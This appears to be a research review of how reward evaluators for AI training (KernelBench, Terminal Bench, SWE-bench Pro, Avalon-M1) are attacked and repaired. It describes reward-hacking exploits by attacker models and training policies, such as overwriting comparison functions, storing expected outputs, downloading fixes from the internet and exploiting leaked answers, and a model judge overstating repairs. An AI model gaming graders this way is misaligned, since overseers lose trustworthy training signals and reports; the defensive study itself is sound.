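The zeros for KernelBench don't show that the repairs would stop a policy in training, which gets a score for every attempt and can adapt. The attackers wrote their submissions once, without learning any verdicts, and Zhong and colleagues scored those same submissions with each version of the evaluator, so the test covered only attacks that nobody had adapted to the repairs.

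The repaired KernelBench evaluator also rejected every honest solution at first. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the benchmark's reference solution in place of a solver model. The reference solution never calls the standard function for compiling custom GPU code, although the task instructions use it as their example, so validation missed a patch that broke this function. The fixer then relaxed two defences, which raised the honest pass rates to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus and let no attacks back in. The strict evaluator from round five had likewise rejected every honest solution while stopping all of Gemini's attacks without hints, but after the same relaxation it let in 61% of those attacks.

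On Terminal Bench, the honest pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2% even though a model played the solver. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added tests that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. These tests stopped submissions that faked a sign of success, but also rejected honest ones that had changed the statistical model in a reasonable way. One task couldn't be repaired because it asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the container.

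### Isolating the evaluator first

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues move the evaluator to a separate container before the first attack and copy in only the files it needs to grade. For every patch, a reviewer looks for weakened tests, the evaluator has to accept known honest solutions, and a solver without hints has to pass. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

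| Evaluator | Attacks without the evaluator's code | Attacks with the code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate container | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repaired once, after a batch of up to 15 successful attacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repaired repeatedly | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Repaired repeatedly, without checks on the patches | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

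Repeated repair worked better than a single repair because each attack on a patched evaluator reveals what the agent can still tamper with. In one task, the evaluator had moved to its own container but still received the whole project directory, including tests that the agent could replace. After the fixer restricted the files, the hacker disabled a comparison function in a shared library. The fixer wrote its own function, and the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer put the comparison directly into the tests. In a later trial, Opus 5 beat the evaluator with the single repair in all three attempts but never beat the repeatedly repaired one.

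On 53 KernelBench tasks, none of Opus 5's attacks beat the repaired evaluators when it had no access to their code, but 81.1% did when it had access. Most policies in training can't read the evaluator's code, so the lower figure is closer to their situation, but it is a safe guide only as long as they don't learn how the evaluator works. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues leave training a policy on the repaired evaluators to future work.

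### Designing for hostile submissions

Developers can also expect attacks from the start. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Zeng, Liu and Lin present 69 programming tasks in which an agent extends its own code over 5 to 15 steps. The evaluator has to build and run this code after every step, so they treat it as potentially adversarial and block four kinds of shortcut:

- *Tampering with the grader.* The evaluator rebuilds the program from its source. It runs the program under an account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and stops the agent's processes before it computes the reward. If a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, the reward is zero.
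- *Memorizing expected outputs.* Most graded cases are hidden. In tasks that reward speed, the evaluator generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and speed.
- *Delegating the work.* Most tasks block the public network. The evaluator searches the agent's files for existing programs that already do the job, and monitors whether the submission hands work to another process.
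- *Passing checks without doing the work.* Trivial programs have to fail. In a web page layout task, one display setting is correct for most elements, so an element counts only if all its layout values are right.

The first defence mainly addresses misused features and weird-machine exploits, and the last addresses gaps in the specification. Zeng, Liu and Lin then attacked early versions of their evaluators and found more problems. In a cryptography task, a submission that stored its earlier outputs appeared to make a function 194 times faster, while the reference solution made it 38 times faster. The evaluator now changes the input on every timed call.

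They tested each new check on the attack that prompted it and on the reference solutions. The KernelBench experience shows that a check can accept the reference solution and still reject other legitimate ones.

### Fuzzing answer checkers

Developers can use rules to generate thousands of wrong answers for testing a checker that reads short answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray did this for mathematics, tool calls and small programs. The cases include responses with two contradictory answers, tool calls with the wrong values, and programs that print the expected result instead of returning it. Ray ran each case through a loose and a strict version of the same checker and looked for cases that only the loose one accepted.

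The loose checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray planted the bugs and designed the cases to trigger them, so these rates don't show how common such bugs are. The effects of individual repairs are more informative. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong answers the mathematics checker accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers after that removed none of the remaining 28.

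Ray also tried existing checkers. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct number without marking it as the final answer. Whether this is an error depends on the format the developer wants. Another program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test never reached the checks on their content.

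### Counting wrong patches

Incorrect patches for real software are harder to identify. An attacker asked for an incorrect patch may return the correct one, especially when the fix is small. Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. This reduced the share of tasks counted as hackable in the first audit from 28.6% to 22.4%.

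A patch can also behave differently and still be a valid fix. For the stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8% when any difference in behaviour counted, but 21.8% when only differences on inputs described in the bug report counted. The true rate for this attacker probably lies between the two.

Rajan checked repairs in the same way. Of the model-written tests that ran properly on the reference patch, 61.9% rejected it. In a version of the process without this check, a model judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had repaired only one.

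Zhang used the untrained policy in place of an attacker. For each exercise, Zhang sampled 16 programs from it and counted those that passed the short test suite but failed the long one. The exercises with many such programs were largely the ones where training later rewarded programs that failed the long suite, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 is a perfect match). The count predicts where training will reward errors, but not how much harm those errors will do, and in Zhang's runs the harm was small.

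### Searching in the wrong place

Zhang's policies mostly made ordinary mistakes, which an attacker told to cheat might not produce. An attacking model may also use its whole budget on exploits that the policy will never produce. Lyu and colleagues could predict which exploit came first only by combining their audit of the judge with the policy's tendencies. About 4,000 samples from the policy, or 5% of the responses in one training run, were enough to find every pattern that could win. Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error without an attacker or a policy, but they needed an exact reward for comparison.

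Different kinds of test find different errors. Rajan had an agent attack graders for scientific tasks, with an hour for each attempt, and it beat none of the 61 it finished. Rajan then took correct outputs for 40 tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as scaling or shuffling the numbers. Five graders still accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum were missing.

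Training can turn up hacks that every earlier test missed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training teams of agents in 147 environments. They audited the environments beforehand, but discovered many kinds of hack only from the training record. By the end of the run, they had made 305 repairs to the code of 114 environments, though some repairs fixed ordinary faults. The most widespread problem, found in 60 environments, was feedback or error messages that revealed part of the reference answer.

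Like the BenchJack researchers, they recommend scoring submissions that make no real attempt. In one environment, a program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Another grader multiplied the pass rates on valid and invalid cases, so a program that always gave the same verdict scored zero. But random guessing gets half of each right, which gives it a quarter of the maximum score. In a simulation, guessing scored eight times as much as a partial reference solution.

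### Repairs that move the problem

After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the history of a set of coding tasks, the policy downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The answer was no longer in the project's history, but the environment still let the policy get it elsewhere. BenchJack got around the filter on SWE-bench's configuration files in much the same way.

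A compiler task shows how to block a whole class of attacks. Its test programs were public, so agents could store the correct outputs in a table. To prevent this, the evaluator renamed variables and changed the spacing before grading. One agent built a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247 when the best honest score was 289. Deeper changes to the programs defeated this table in 98.6% of cases. Zarov and colleagues consider newly generated programs the complete fix, because no table can contain their outputs in advance.

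Even a large repair effort may leave many flaws. Maintainers spent 404 engineering hours on SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23.

Stricter checks can also create a false training signal, because the policy learns to avoid honest work that the evaluator rejects. Zarov and colleagues had to correct cases in which their own defences blocked honest programs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes looking for unfair rejections during training by checking whether hidden tests demanded anything the task had not mentioned.

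### Defences that failed against new attacks

Security researchers have seen long cycles of attack and repair before. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In the best-known case, an image classifier recognises a cat, but after a change that people can't see, it is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole. Researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on the problem in about ten years.

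Many of the defences failed once somebody tested them properly. Carlini demonstrates this with a defence from a leading security conference, a classifier with 92% accuracy on ordinary images. Its developers' own attack raised its accuracy, which should have suggested a problem with the attack. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences' scores on the standard test have improved little since 2020.

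Part of this history clearly applies to reward evaluators. The KernelBench repairs stopped every attack designed without taking them into account, but in the follow-up, most attacks succeeded when the attacking model could read the repaired code. Model judges are neural networks too, so they probably share the underlying weakness of image classifiers.

Evaluators made of ordinary code have an advantage over image classifiers, however, because their developers can change the problem. An image classifier has to give an answer for any picture, whereas a developer can decide which files reach an evaluator, where it runs and whether its test inputs are new. When Opus 5 attacked without access to the evaluator's code, a separate container more than halved the attacks' success, before anyone had repaired a specific flaw. Carlini similarly advises choosing problems that don't require a solution to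 adversarial examples. A policy in training also has less information than the attackers in the image classifier research, who could use the classifier's parameters.

It is harder to find out whether an evaluator is secure than whether a classifier is. Carlini expects to be able to judge a new defence of a classifier in two days by following gradients, but a test script has no gradients to follow. With language models, it is hard even to write a mathematical measure of failure, and text can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. A failed attack on an evaluator is therefore weaker evidence of security than a failed attack on a classifier.

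Carlini recommends testing against an adversary even if the worry is accidental failure, because if a deliberate attacker can't cause a failure, one won't happen by chance. This is true of an ideal attacker, who would find any failure that exists, but real attackers have limited time and imagination, and a long training run can reach failures they missed.

### What a test report should contain

"We attacked the evaluator and found nothing" tells a developer very little. A useful report has at least five parts:

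- *The attacker.* The report should name the model and say what it could see. Rajan's attackers saw the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which a policy normally wouldn't. When Rajan withheld them, Sonnet 5.5's success rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0% of tasks.
- *The budget.* This includes the number of attempts and of independent runs. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each of three runs, but 35 in all three together, so a single run missed about a fifth of them.
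- *The exploits found.* For each one, the report should say which component wrongly trusted which, and how somebody confirmed that the submission was wrong. A bare count doesn't show whether a repair closed the whole class.
- *The honest solutions lost.* The evaluator should grade honest work from several models before and after the repairs. One version of the KernelBench evaluator accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions but only 22% of Opus's, because Opus preferred a different way of calling a GPU library.
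- *A retest.* A fresh attacker that played no part in the repairs should attack the final version and see its verdicts. Rescoring old attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work.

The budget matters most when the attacker finds nothing. If 49 independent attempts all fail, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 6% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Such a test would miss an exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts more than 99% of the time.

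A report also goes out of date as the policy learns. Zarov and colleagues repeated their audit every one to three days during training, each time on 10,000 to 100,000 new sessions. They looked for signs such as a large group of sessions with exactly the same score, then reconstructed the best submissions to see what they did.
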